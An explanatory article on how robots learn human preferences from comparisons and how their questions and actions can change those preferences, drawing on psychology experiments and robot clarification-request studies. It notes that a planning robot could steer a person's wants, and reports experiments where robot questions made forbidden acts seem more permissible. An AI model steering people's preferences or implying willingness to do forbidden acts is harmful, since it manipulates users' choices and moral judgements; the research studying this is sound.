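# Reactive human preferences: when a robot's questions and actions change what a person wants

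## How robots learn what people want, and how they can change it

Preference learning is the branch of robotics that tries to infer how a person wants a robot to behave from their choices, rankings and corrections. Its methods mostly assume that what the person wants stays the same while the robot asks questions and acts, but it can change. For example, a commuter might tell her self-driving car to drive cautiously, and the car might then stay behind a slow van for ten minutes. By then the car's caution has helped to make her impatient, so when it asks whether to keep its distance or overtake, she chooses to overtake, which she would have refused at the start of the trip.

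A reactive preference is one that changes in response to what a robot asks, shows or does. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis on robots that learn from comparisons, describes the same kind of change in drivers, who get impatient when stuck behind a slow driver, make drastic manoeuvres, and may give efficiency more weight relative to collision avoidance than they usually would. If a commuter stuck behind a slow van answers her car's question differently than before, she may now want speed more than safety, but she may also have noticed something about the van or misread the question. The car would record the same tap on the screen in each case.

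### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard method starts from a reward function, a rule that scores behaviours by how much the person wants them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Users differ on how fast the robot should move and how far it should stay from obstacles, so a designer can't program these preferences in advance. The designer can instead list the features that might matter, such as speed and distance, and let the robot learn how much each one matters to its user.

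Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning one complete run of states and actions, and Φ(ξ) for the list of its feature values. The reward is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

where ω is the list of weights. Learning what the person wants reduces to learning ω. To do so the robot puts a preference query: it shows two or more trajectories and asks which one the person likes best.

People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the method needs a model of how answers arise from weights. The usual one is the softmax choice model, under which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For a query Q,

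P(person picks ξ | Q, ω) = exp(R(ξ)) / (sum of exp(R(ξ′)) over all options ξ′ in Q)

With two options, the probability of choosing each one depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

After each answer, the robot updates its estimate using Bayes' rule. The new probability of each candidate set of weights ω is proportional to its old probability times the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer.

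For example, suppose the car scores manoeuvres on two features, progress and safety margin. Overtaking scores 1 on progress and 0 on margin, and staying behind the van scores 0 and 1. Suppose also that the car's model includes only two kinds of passenger. A cautious passenger has weights of 1 for progress and 3 for margin, so overtaking is worth 1 to her and staying is worth 3. A hurried passenger has weights of 2 and 1, so overtaking is worth 2 and staying is worth 1. Under the softmax model, the cautious passenger has a 12% chance of choosing to overtake and the hurried one has a 73% chance. The car initially assigns equal probability to each kind. The commuter then chooses to stay. Cautious passengers stay 88% of the time and hurried ones 27%, so the probability that she is cautious rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

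Ten minutes later she chooses to overtake. The same calculation lowers the probability of "cautious" to about 35%. If she had given the two answers in the opposite order, the result would have been the same, because Bayes' rule here multiplies probabilities, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Such a learner cannot represent that she wanted one thing earlier and another thing now. It is also slow to register a real change. If she had chosen to stay five times before her mood changed, the probability of "cautious" would still be 62% after three overtaking answers in a row, and it would take a fourth to bring it below 50%.

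Each answer costs the person time, so much of the research concerns which question to ask next. This is active query selection. An older approach, volume removal, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it has an embarrassing optimum, a query whose options are all identical, and even its ordinary output can be nearly useless: a robot that wants to learn a preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second might offer 4.9 against 5.1. They proposed choosing the query with the largest information gain:

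information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own expected uncertainty in answering)

A question scores well on this measure when the robot cannot predict the reply but the person can give it with confidence. For the car at even odds, a choice between staying and overtaking provides about 0.30 bits, while a choice between two identical manoeuvres provides none. The designer subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking once even the best question has negative net value. Bıyık and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on factors such as answering time or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. A designer could also add a penalty for a question's effect on the person's mood or wants, but would need a model of that effect.

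### Hidden states and the feedback loop

Roboticists usually describe a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. Each state fully describes the world at one moment. In Bıyık's introductory example, a robot reaches for an object on a desk, and the state contains the positions and velocities of both. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

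No sensor on the car measures the commuter's impatience. Her impatience is a latent state, meaning something about a person that affects their choices but that the robot cannot observe. Trust, beliefs and goals are also latent states. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has the same parts as an MDP, but the state is hidden. The robot receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a probability distribution over what the state might be. When some of the state is visible, like the positions of the cars, and some is hidden, like the passenger's mood, the robot can use a mixed-observability model (MOMDP), which needs a probability distribution over only the hidden part.

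Seen this way, learning from comparisons is already a simple POMDP. The weights are the hidden state, questions are the actions and answers are the observations. Its peculiarity is that the hidden state never moves. Let z(t) stand for the person's latent state at step t and u(t) for whatever the robot asks, shows or does at that step. Three different assumptions about the person then look like this:

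- static: z(t+1) = z(t)
- spontaneous change: z(t+1) depends on z(t) and on outside events, but not on u(t)
- reactive change: z(t+1) depends on u(t) as well

A commuter's preferences change spontaneously if she becomes impatient because her phone reminds her of a meeting, and reactively if she becomes impatient because the car has spent ten minutes behind a van. Both kinds of change can happen on one trip, and a robot that assumes preferences are fixed fails under both, but they need different remedies. When the change is spontaneous, the robot only has to keep up, for example by giving old answers less weight. Reactive change is partly caused by the robot's own behaviour, so a robot that plans ahead can steer the person, whether or not anyone designed it to. Later work models changing preferences formally, either as reward dynamics (a set of reward functions with a rule for moving between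 them) or as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the machine's actions can alter the reward.

The reactive case forms a loop:

robot asks or acts → the person's latent state shifts → the next answer shifts → the robot's estimate shifts → the robot asks or acts again

In this loop, the car stays behind the van, the commuter grows impatient and votes to overtake, the estimate moves towards "hurried", and the car starts to drive more boldly. The loop could then settle or oscillate. A few bold manoeuvres might frighten her back into caution, and the car would then hold back until she lost patience again. A static learner would treat her changes of preference as unusually noisy answers. Bıyık makes this point about people who move between two sets of weights, because their switching looks like noise to a method that fits a single reward function.

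Active query selection tightens the feedback loop between robot and user, because the robot's current estimate of the user's preferences also determines its next question. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect. As the estimate gets close to the user's true preferences, the most informative trajectories are those that score about equally under the estimate, and these tend to earn almost no reward from the user. The user therefore sees poor behaviour and no progress, even though the robot is learning well. To address this, the researchers combined information gain with a search that gradually moves towards behaviours the user has ranked highly. Participants who taught real robots preferred the combination, giving it a mean rating of 1.48 against 0.63 for information gain alone. The study did not measure whether a discouraging run of questions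 changed participants' underlying preferences, but it does show that the choice of questions affects the person in ways the learner's equations do not include.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adopts as an axiom that people construct their preferences through interaction, including when researchers elicit and measure them. On this view, a person doesn't have a finished set of weights before the robot asks its first question. The axiom draws support from philosophy, psychology and research on interface design, but experiments are needed to determine how strongly it holds for a person answering a robot's questions.

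### Four things that can change

When the commuter's answer flips from "stay" to "overtake", any of four things may have moved.

Her objective may have changed, so that she now cares more about progress and less about safety margin. This is a change of preference in the strict sense, represented in the model by a change in ω.

Or her beliefs may have changed. She still wants a safe ride above all, but she has seen that the van's load is coming loose, so staying behind it no longer looks safer than passing it. Her weights are the same, but the outcomes she expects from each option have changed.

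The change may be in her strategy, which is how she acts to get what she wants, given what she believes. She may want a slightly brisker ride but believe the car under-reacts to her answers, so she always chooses the bolder option and expects the car to move only part of the way toward it.

Finally, her reported answer may have changed without any change in what she wants. The car's prompt mentioned journey time, so she thought about journey time and tapped the faster option. Fatigue or a slip of the finger could also change her answer in this way.

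The earlier example shows how poorly choices alone distinguish these cases. The chance of overtaking depends only on the reward of overtaking minus the reward of staying. For the cautious commuter, this difference is 1 − 3 = −2. If her weights change to the hurried ones, it becomes 2 − 1 = +1. If her weights stay cautious but she comes to believe that the two options are equally safe, or simply doesn't think about safety while answering, the safety term drops out and the difference is again +1. She would overtake 73% of the time in all three cases, so the car cannot learn which change occurred by repeating that question. She may also choose to overtake when nothing has changed, since under the softmax model a cautious passenger does so 12% of the time.

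But the right response differs from case to case. If the person's objective has changed, the car has a reason to drive differently for as long as the change lasts. If only the person's belief about one van has changed, the car should pass that van but drive as before behind the next one. If a badly chosen prompt produced the person's answer, the car should perhaps not change its driving at all.

Varied questions help somewhat in telling whether a passenger's weights have changed or the passenger has only noticed something new. A passenger with new weights should answer differently about vans, junctions and parking, whereas one who has noticed a loose load should differ only behind that van. But Bıyık cites theoretical results which imply that when answers come from a mixture of several reward functions, pairwise comparisons sometimes cannot identify those functions, and therefore turns to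 full rankings of several options. Telling reactive from spontaneous change also requires some estimate of what the person would have answered had the robot asked or done something else. One commuter on one trip cannot provide this, but an experimenter can obtain it by varying the robot's behaviour across people or occasions.

Corrections raise the same problem. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) analysed 876 occasions on which 120 people interrupted a robot and redirected it, to learn a value function (a score for the robot's behaviour) from how people corrected the robot and when they stepped in. Nobody can observe a person's real value function, so Wang tested whether the learned ones could be used to infer the person's intended goal and predict corrections. One method in the comparison, adapted from an earlier system called MILE, tries to separate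 the person's objective from their beliefs about the robot. It fits one function for what the person wants and a second for what they expect of the robot, and it predicts an interruption when the first exceeds the second by more than some threshold. The first function is trained on both the corrective movements and the decisions to interrupt, and the second only on the decisions to interrupt. The separation therefore depends on an assumption about what each behaviour reveals. If that assumption is wrong for some user, the method will still return two functions, but they won't correctly represent what that person wants and expects.

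### What recent robot papers assume

Bıyık assumes a stationary reward function in most of the thesis. When dropping the assumption, Bıyık acknowledges it and comments that a stationary reward cannot match human preferences in every environment. Several later papers keep the assumption in different forms, usually without comment.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot choose the setting of each question as well as the trajectories. For example, a delivery robot can simulate a map with gravel in place of grass if routes across that map would better reveal what the user cares about. A route's features depend on the map, but the user's weights on those features are assumed to stay the same, so the robot pools answers from all the maps into a single estimate of the weights. This is a fairly strong version of the static-preference assumption, because showing people unfamiliar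 terrain could plausibly change their minds about terrain.

Dennler and colleagues' model gives each user one fixed list of weights and treats successive rankings as independent given those weights. This independence lets a robot multiply probabilities together, as the car did above. Because the weights are also fixed, one question can't have a lasting effect on the answer to the next in this model.

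Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into a small number of groups instead of assuming that one reward function suits everyone. Their method learns a reward function for each group from labels of "good" and "bad" on recorded behaviour, and they tested it on simulated walking and running tasks. Each user stays in one group throughout, so the method accounts for differences between people but not for changes in one person over time. They want few reward functions because United States regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, and a manufacturer can validate a handful of control policies far more easily than one for every patient. A policy that followed each patient's changing preferences would be even harder to certify.

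Wang also uses a fixed value function, although the work is about change over time. One hypothesis is that the person's rating of the robot's behaviour keeps falling until they interrupt; another is that the rating first rises to a peak and then falls. In both, the behaviour gets worse while the person's standard stays the same. A person losing patience with steady behaviour might interrupt at the same moment, but under the model this would count as a reaction to the robot's movements.

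In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot watches a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person, and works out which features the demonstrations neglected. It then asks comparison questions about those features, telling the person which feature it is unsure about and asking them to focus on it. The mathematical model assumes that the person has one true list of weights, but it also gives each feature an attention value for each question. A value of zero removes that feature from the answer, just as the safety term dropped out for the distracted commuter. The robot's questions deliberately change the person's reported answer, on the assumption that their objective stays the same.

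Twelve people tested the method, answering ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The explanations significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended reward, made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. The experimenters had told everyone what to aim for (keep the mug upright and close to the table, stay away from the laptop and the human), so they had a right answer to score against, but the study could hardly have detected a change in what participants themselves wanted. The improvement also can't be attributed to attention alone, because the robot interpreted the answers differently in the explanation conditions. Some participants disliked the narrowed focus. One was unsure how far to put the named feature ahead of the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help. The simulations support these complaints.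 The robot can't learn how to trade the neglected features against the rest from answers that concern only the neglected ones, and with one neglected feature its performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

The static-preference assumption has some merit for a short session. Ten questions may take only a few minutes, most people's views on coffee mugs won't change in that time, and a simpler model needs fewer answers. The assumption is harder to defend when robots stay with people for weeks, and some recent work allows for change. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) represents a choice between options as a network of weighted arguments for and against each one, which users can add to or re-weight. Its definitions explicitly allow preferences and arguments to change over a long interaction, and the robot's decision changes with them, without retraining.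 This lets a robot adapt to a user who has changed. To predict that its own next question will change the user, the robot would also need a rule that links the question to the user's next state.

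## Whether answering a question changes a preference: experiments in psychology

A robot that learns from comparisons is designed on the assumption that its questions don't change a person's preferences. Psychologists have been testing this assumption since the 1950s, mostly with posters, holiday destinations and small gambles. Much of their early evidence had a statistical flaw that nobody described in full until 2010, so the size of the effect is still in dispute.

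### Do people look up their preferences or make them up?

Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that when choices are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments, people work out a preference when asked rather than consult a "master list". Economists have traditionally supposed that people do have such a list, a complete ranking of everything they might choose, and that a question only reads off the relevant part. To work out a preference, people might start from a conspicuous number and adjust it, or go by whichever attribute seems most important. The method they use depends partly on the question, so a different question can produce a different preference.

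Slovic also describes a position in between, which he takes from the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. Values might be like body temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it and that people report with some error. The softmax choice model treats preferences this way, since it combines fixed weights with noisy answers.

If preferences exist before the question, two equivalent ways of asking should put the options in the same order. Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein tested this on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, using pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

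- safer bet: 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips, 1/12 chance of losing 24
- long shot: 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips, 10/12 chance of losing 5

Gamblers first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but about 88% of the time the gambler put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot. Someone who sticks to both of those answers can lose money indefinitely. An experimenter can sell them the long shot at their high price, swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, buy that back at their lower price, and start again.

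Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They listed thirteen objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted despite their controls. Later experimenters eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to the pricing question. In 90% of the cases they diagnosed, people's prices conflicted with their choices about the same bet, and the most common error was to overprice the long shot. Asking for a price seems to draw attention to the amounts of money at stake. When the prizes were cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also happen outside gambling. When asked to choose, people preferred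 cleaner air to a better computer, but they put a higher cash value on the computer. Of the respondents, 41% reversed in this way.

In their later book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people construct preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. But reversals alone can't show that preferences are constructed, because they could also occur if people had stable values that choosing and pricing each measured with a different bias. Reversals also don't show that a question still affects a person's preferences after they answer it. To test that, an experimenter has to ask one question and see whether it changes the answer to the next.

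### Choosing something and then liking it more

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment that tested whether making a choice changes a preference. Dozens of later experiments have used his design, the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they rated or ranked similarly, and then rate or rank the whole set again. On average, the chosen item scores higher the second time and the rejected one scores lower. The usual measure of this change is the spread, the rise of the chosen item plus the fall of the rejected one.

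The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance. A person who turns down an item with some attractive features feels uncomfortable, and relieves the discomfort by liking that item less and the chosen one more. Another explanation is that people work out what they like by observing their own behaviour, much as they would with a stranger. Dan Ariely and Michael Norton made a similar argument in 2008, that actions create preferences as well as reveal them. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a certain shampoo but forgets that she was in a rush that day or that it was on promotion. She concludes that she must like it and buys it again.

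Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the spread can appear even if no one's preferences change. They make three mild assumptions: ratings follow preferences without systematic bias, ratings contain some noise, and choices depend at least partly on preferences.

Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a Monet poster and 8 for a Van Gogh, and neither number changes. Each time she rates a poster, she is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. In the first round she happens to rate the Monet too high and the Van Gogh too low, so she gives both 7. The experimenter is looking for closely matched pairs, so he selects these two and asks her to choose between them. Under the softmax model, a true difference of 2 gives her an 88% chance of choosing the Van Gogh. When she rates the posters again, her ratings will average 6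 for the Monet and 8 for the Van Gogh, whatever she chose.

If she took the Van Gogh, the chosen poster has risen by one point and the rejected one has fallen by one, a spread of +2. If she took the Monet, the spread is −2. The average is therefore

(0.88 × 2) + (0.12 × −2) ≈ 1.5 points

The participant's first ratings were slightly wrong, and her choice indicated the direction of the error. An experimenter who expected an average spread of zero would mistakenly conclude that choosing had changed the participant's mind. If the participant had chosen by tossing a coin, the two cases would have cancelled out and the average spread would have been zero.

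Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) with four-year-olds. Each child had rated three items equally; call them an apple, a banana and a cherry. A child who had chosen the apple over the banana then chose between the banana and the cherry. The children took the banana only 37% of the time, and the experimenters, who expected 50%, inferred that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But only three of the six possible rankings put the apple above the banana, and two of those three also put the cherry above the banana. Children with stable tastes should therefore take the banana about a third of the time, close to the 37% observed.

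In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that a mathematical proof by Chen and Risen fails. The proof was meant to establish that the free-choice paradigm must produce a positive spread whenever Chen and Risen's assumptions hold, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi constructed a model that meets every assumption and can still give a negative spread. The result holds when the two items start with identical ratings, as in the poster example. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still consider the paradigm flawed, but they think the old experiments retain some value, since a bias that can go either way doesn't easily explain decades of positive results.

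Simulations by Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, weaken that defence. The artificial participants' true preferences never changed, yet under ordinary conditions the simulations produced a positive spread, which was large after hard choices and barely noticeable after easy ones. Dissonance theorists predict this pattern because an easy choice causes little discomfort, and they had long counted it as evidence for their theory.

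### Experiments that remove the artefact

One remedy is to measure the artefact and subtract it. Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them between the two rankings and half after the second. The prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who chose between the rankings and by 1.75 places among those who chose afterwards, and the difference was not significant. The choice could not have caused the movement in the second group, because those students had not yet made it when they ranked the prints again. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, they found a significant effect (p = 0.046) that would have been interpreted as a change of attitude.

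In a second experiment with higher stakes, 100 students knew that they would receive the poster they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the first and second rankings and 0.94 for those who chose after both, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). If that difference is real, the choice itself accounts for about half of the apparent change.

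Another remedy is to make sure the choice reveals nothing about the person. Sharot (2010) told participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations that would flash on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed nonsense strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked for them. Johansson (2013) also separated choices from tastes, by misleading people about which option they had chosen. These people came to prefer the option they wrongly believed they had chosen.

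Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments and usually express an effect in standard deviations, written d. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Izuma and Murayama pooled the four properly controlled experiments they had and got d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants. It estimated d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect. This is the better estimate because it draws on about ten times as many studies, and it puts the real effect at roughly two thirds of what psychologists used to report.

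In a large preregistered experiment with monetary lotteries, Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no evidence that choosing or rejecting an option changes a person's preference for it. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was randomly assigned to be plainly better or plainly worse. Almost anyone who likes money would reject the target when the alternative was better and choose it when the alternative was worse, so the experimenters could steer this choice without deception, and it revealed nothing about the participant's tastes. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, neither of which was plainly better. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it.

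The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of choice. People sacrifice nothing when they take the obviously better of two lotteries, so they have no discomfort to relieve, whereas the free-choice experiments ask them to give up something they like about as much as what they take. A lottery is also fully described by its prizes and probabilities, while people have to imagine much more about a holiday destination from its name, which perhaps gives them more room to revise how much they like it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic limit their conclusion to decisions about risk, but their result does count against the idea that any choice, however trivial, makes people like the chosen option more.

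Psychologists are more certain that the effect occurs than why it occurs. Dissonance theory, one proposed explanation, had a setback recently when Vaidis and colleagues failed to replicate a related experiment. In that experiment, people write an argument against their own opinion and are expected to move towards the position they argued for. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* raises the possibility that the replication failed because of its laboratory settings and other features of the method.

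A person who likes an option more because they chose it will tend to choose it again. To someone learning the person's preferences from their answers, the repeated choice will look like confirmation that the first answer was right.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

A question can also influence an answer by containing an irrelevant number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report six experiments on this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In the best known, they showed business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked the students whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth.

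The prices made sense relative to one another. Nearly all the students, whatever their digits, would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. An observer who saw only one student's prices might well assume that stable preferences had produced them. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the pattern can't be a rational response to information, that experience with a good doesn't reduce it, and that it isn't unique to cash prices. In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they suggest that people may not even know whether a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant.

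Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) and Maniadis and colleagues (2014), who repeated experiments of this kind and found weaker anchoring. The $40 gap is therefore better read as one experiment's striking result than as the typical size of the effect.

Anchoring also matters less for some questions than for others. If an anchor raises a person's valuation of two similar products by the same amount, it won't change which one they choose, but it will distort their answers about how much of one thing, such as money, they would give up for another.

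### Asking people what they intend to do

Preferences matter mostly because people act on them, and questions can change actions too. The psychologist Steven Sherman first described this effect in 1980 as "the self-erasing nature of errors of prediction". People mispredict what they will do, but predicting an action makes them more likely to do it, which can make the prediction correct. Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect. Experimenters measure it by asking some people whether they intend or expect to do something, not asking others, and later comparing what the two groups do.

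*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 published tests and estimated the effect at 0.24 standard deviations. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) pooled 96 studies and estimated it at 0.14. The second review included questions about past behaviour as well as intentions, and its estimate depended on the studies' risk of bias. If half of the people who weren't asked would go for a health check, then by the usual conversion an effect of 0.24 would mean that about 61% of those asked would go, and 0.14 would mean about 56%. One question could make a noticeable difference across a whole population, but knowing that a particular person was asked would do little to help an observer predict what that person will do.

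These averages cover a wide range of cases. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues note in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect* that researchers have asked many different questions about many different behaviours. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for socially desirable behaviours, which suggests that a question may work partly by reminding people of what they think they ought to do.

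Whether a question changes what a person wants depends on how it influences behaviour. It might bring an existing attitude to mind, which leaves the person's objective unchanged. It might create dissonance between what someone has said and what they have done. Or it might lead them to imagine the action, which then comes more easily. *When questions change behavior* supports this last explanation with three experiments in which asking had more influence when the behaviour was easy to picture. But Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these mechanisms across their 116 tests. The effect is therefore good evidence that questions influence behaviour, but only weak evidence that they influence preferences.

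### How long the changes last

Most free-choice experiments collect the second rating within minutes of the choice, so it might reflect a lasting change in what the person wants, or only how they feel about a poster while they still remember taking it. Izuma and colleagues used the choice-at-the-end control in a brain-imaging study and found that activity in a region associated with reward shifted along with the ratings, which suggests that the change is not limited to what people say. But they too measured the change soon after the choice, so it could still be temporary.

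The main evidence for a long-lasting change comes from a later experiment by Sharot and colleagues, who invited participants back after three years. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, participants still rated holiday destinations they had chosen more highly, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

Izuma and Murayama give two reasons to doubt that the experiment shows a lasting change in preference. First, the experimental group made their choices on the first day, but the choices used as the control came three years later. Noise in people's choices affects the size of the artefact, and nobody knows how that noise changes over three years, so subtracting the control result may leave part of the artefact in place. Second, the original researchers reported a significant difference between the two conditions on the first day but not at the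 three-year follow-up. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence of an immediate change but doesn't establish a permanent one.

The claim that anchors have lasting effects rests more on theory. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until a person makes a first decision, which then "imprints" them and largely fixes the decisions that follow. If so, the first question in a series would matter far more than the later ones. The consistency that Ariely and colleagues found among each person's prices fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which people remember their earlier answers and try not to contradict them.

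The question-behaviour effect must outlast the conversation, because the action comes after the question. But a single later action can't show whether the person's wants changed or the question was only a reminder. Blind choice is probably the most promising way to find out whether wants change for long. Chance determines what people believe they chose, so the choice reveals nothing about their tastes. An experimenter could therefore wait a month or a year before asking for the second rating without reintroducing the old artefact.

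## Robots whose questions change the person who answers

When a robot asks someone to choose between two actions, the person can also learn about the robot, including what it is willing to do and how much it has understood. An experimenter who asks someone to choose between two posters reveals little about herself. Experiments with robots have found changes in people's moral judgements, in their beliefs about the robot and in how they answer, but these experiments did not test whether a robot's question changed what a person wanted.

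### Asking which of two wrong things to do

If someone tells a robot to fetch the mug and there are two mugs, the robot will probably ask which one they mean. Roboticists call this a clarification request. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, pointed out that such questions cause trouble when the robot ought to refuse the order. If someone tells a robot to run over Tina, it might ask whether they mean Tina Perez or Tina Ortiz. The question implies that the robot would run over at least one of them, even if it would refuse once it had a full name.

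This happens because of the order in which the software works. The robot turns speech into text, parses the sentence and looks for the person or object that each phrase refers to. If it finds two candidates, it immediately asks which one the speaker meant, and it checks whether the action is permissible only after the person replies. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain the implication using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers ask only for information that is relevant and that they need. A robot that would refuse either way doesn't need to know which Tina the speaker meant, so a listener who hears the question assumes that the answer affects what the robot will do. A later refusal to run over one Tina doesn't rule out that the robot would run over the other.

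In the first experiment, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin asked 47 people to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training, standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, whether the robot would think so, and whether it would obey an order to do it. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right, and answered the same three questions again.

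On average, participants' ratings of how permissible the destruction was rose from 2.4 to 3.8. Their ratings of how permissible the robot thought it was rose from 3.1 to 4.6, and their expectation that the robot would obey rose from 4.1 to 5.2. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant still leaned towards thinking the destruction was wrong, but now leaned towards thinking the robot considered it permissible.

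The earlier experiment had no comparison group, so the ratings might have risen just because people answered the same questions twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, therefore repeated it with 60 people and had about half of them imagine an order to inspect the computer rather than destroy it. The robot asked both groups the same left-or-right question, but the ratings rose markedly more among people who had imagined the order to destroy the computer.

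A third experiment replaced the written story with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people a researcher telling Pepper either to inspect a computer or to knock it over, and Pepper asking which computer. Ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group, both for people's own judgement and for the robot's supposed view. The effect is large, but its size is uncertain because each group had only 29 people (the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.5 to 1.6). People who watched the exchange reacted much like those who had imagined giving the order themselves, so a robot's question may also affect bystanders.

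Neither comparison isolates the effect of the robot's question, however. People in the "destroy" and "knock over" groups also encountered a researcher's order to damage a computer. Because she gave the order casually in her own laboratory, they may have assumed she had a good reason for it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and add that repeated exposure to the idea could have had the same effect.

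The higher ratings are also ambiguous. Participants may have concluded that damaging important equipment is acceptable, which would mean that a moral norm had weakened. But Jackson and Williams note that participants may instead have inferred that the robot knew the computers were unimportant, or that its designer had a good reason for letting it knock things over. In those cases, only their beliefs about the situation would have changed, not their moral standards.

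All of the measures were survey answers about moral judgement and beliefs about the robot. The moral question was about what it was permissible for the *robot* to do. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted a computer destroyed, or gave them a chance to act differently. A person can come to think an action more permissible without wanting it more.

### Checking before asking

The remedy that Jackson and Williams propose is to do the moral reasoning first. They built it into DIARC, a software architecture for robots that can already reason about forbidden actions. When an order is ambiguous, the robot makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates each possible meaning there. It sorts the meanings into those it could carry out and those that are forbidden or impossible, and keeps a list of the reasons. What it says next depends on how many acceptable meanings remain:

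- If there are several, the robot asks the person to choose among those only.
- If there is one, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts work.
- If there are none, it explains why it cannot do any of them.

In their demonstration, the robot may fetch objects, except for a fragile vase, but must not destroy any. When told to get "the notebook" when there are two, it still asks an ordinary clarifying question. When told to destroy the notebook, it refuses to destroy either one. When told to get "the vase", it says it will bring the plastic one, because it is not allowed to fetch the fragile one.

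To test the remedy, Jackson and Williams filmed a person arriving first at the office, deciding they deserve a bonus, and asking Pepper to steal the cash box. Each of the 80 participants saw one of two endings. In one, Pepper asked whether the person meant the green cash box or the red one. In the other, it said it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden. Participants who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible and were much more likely to think the robot would agree with them. They also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

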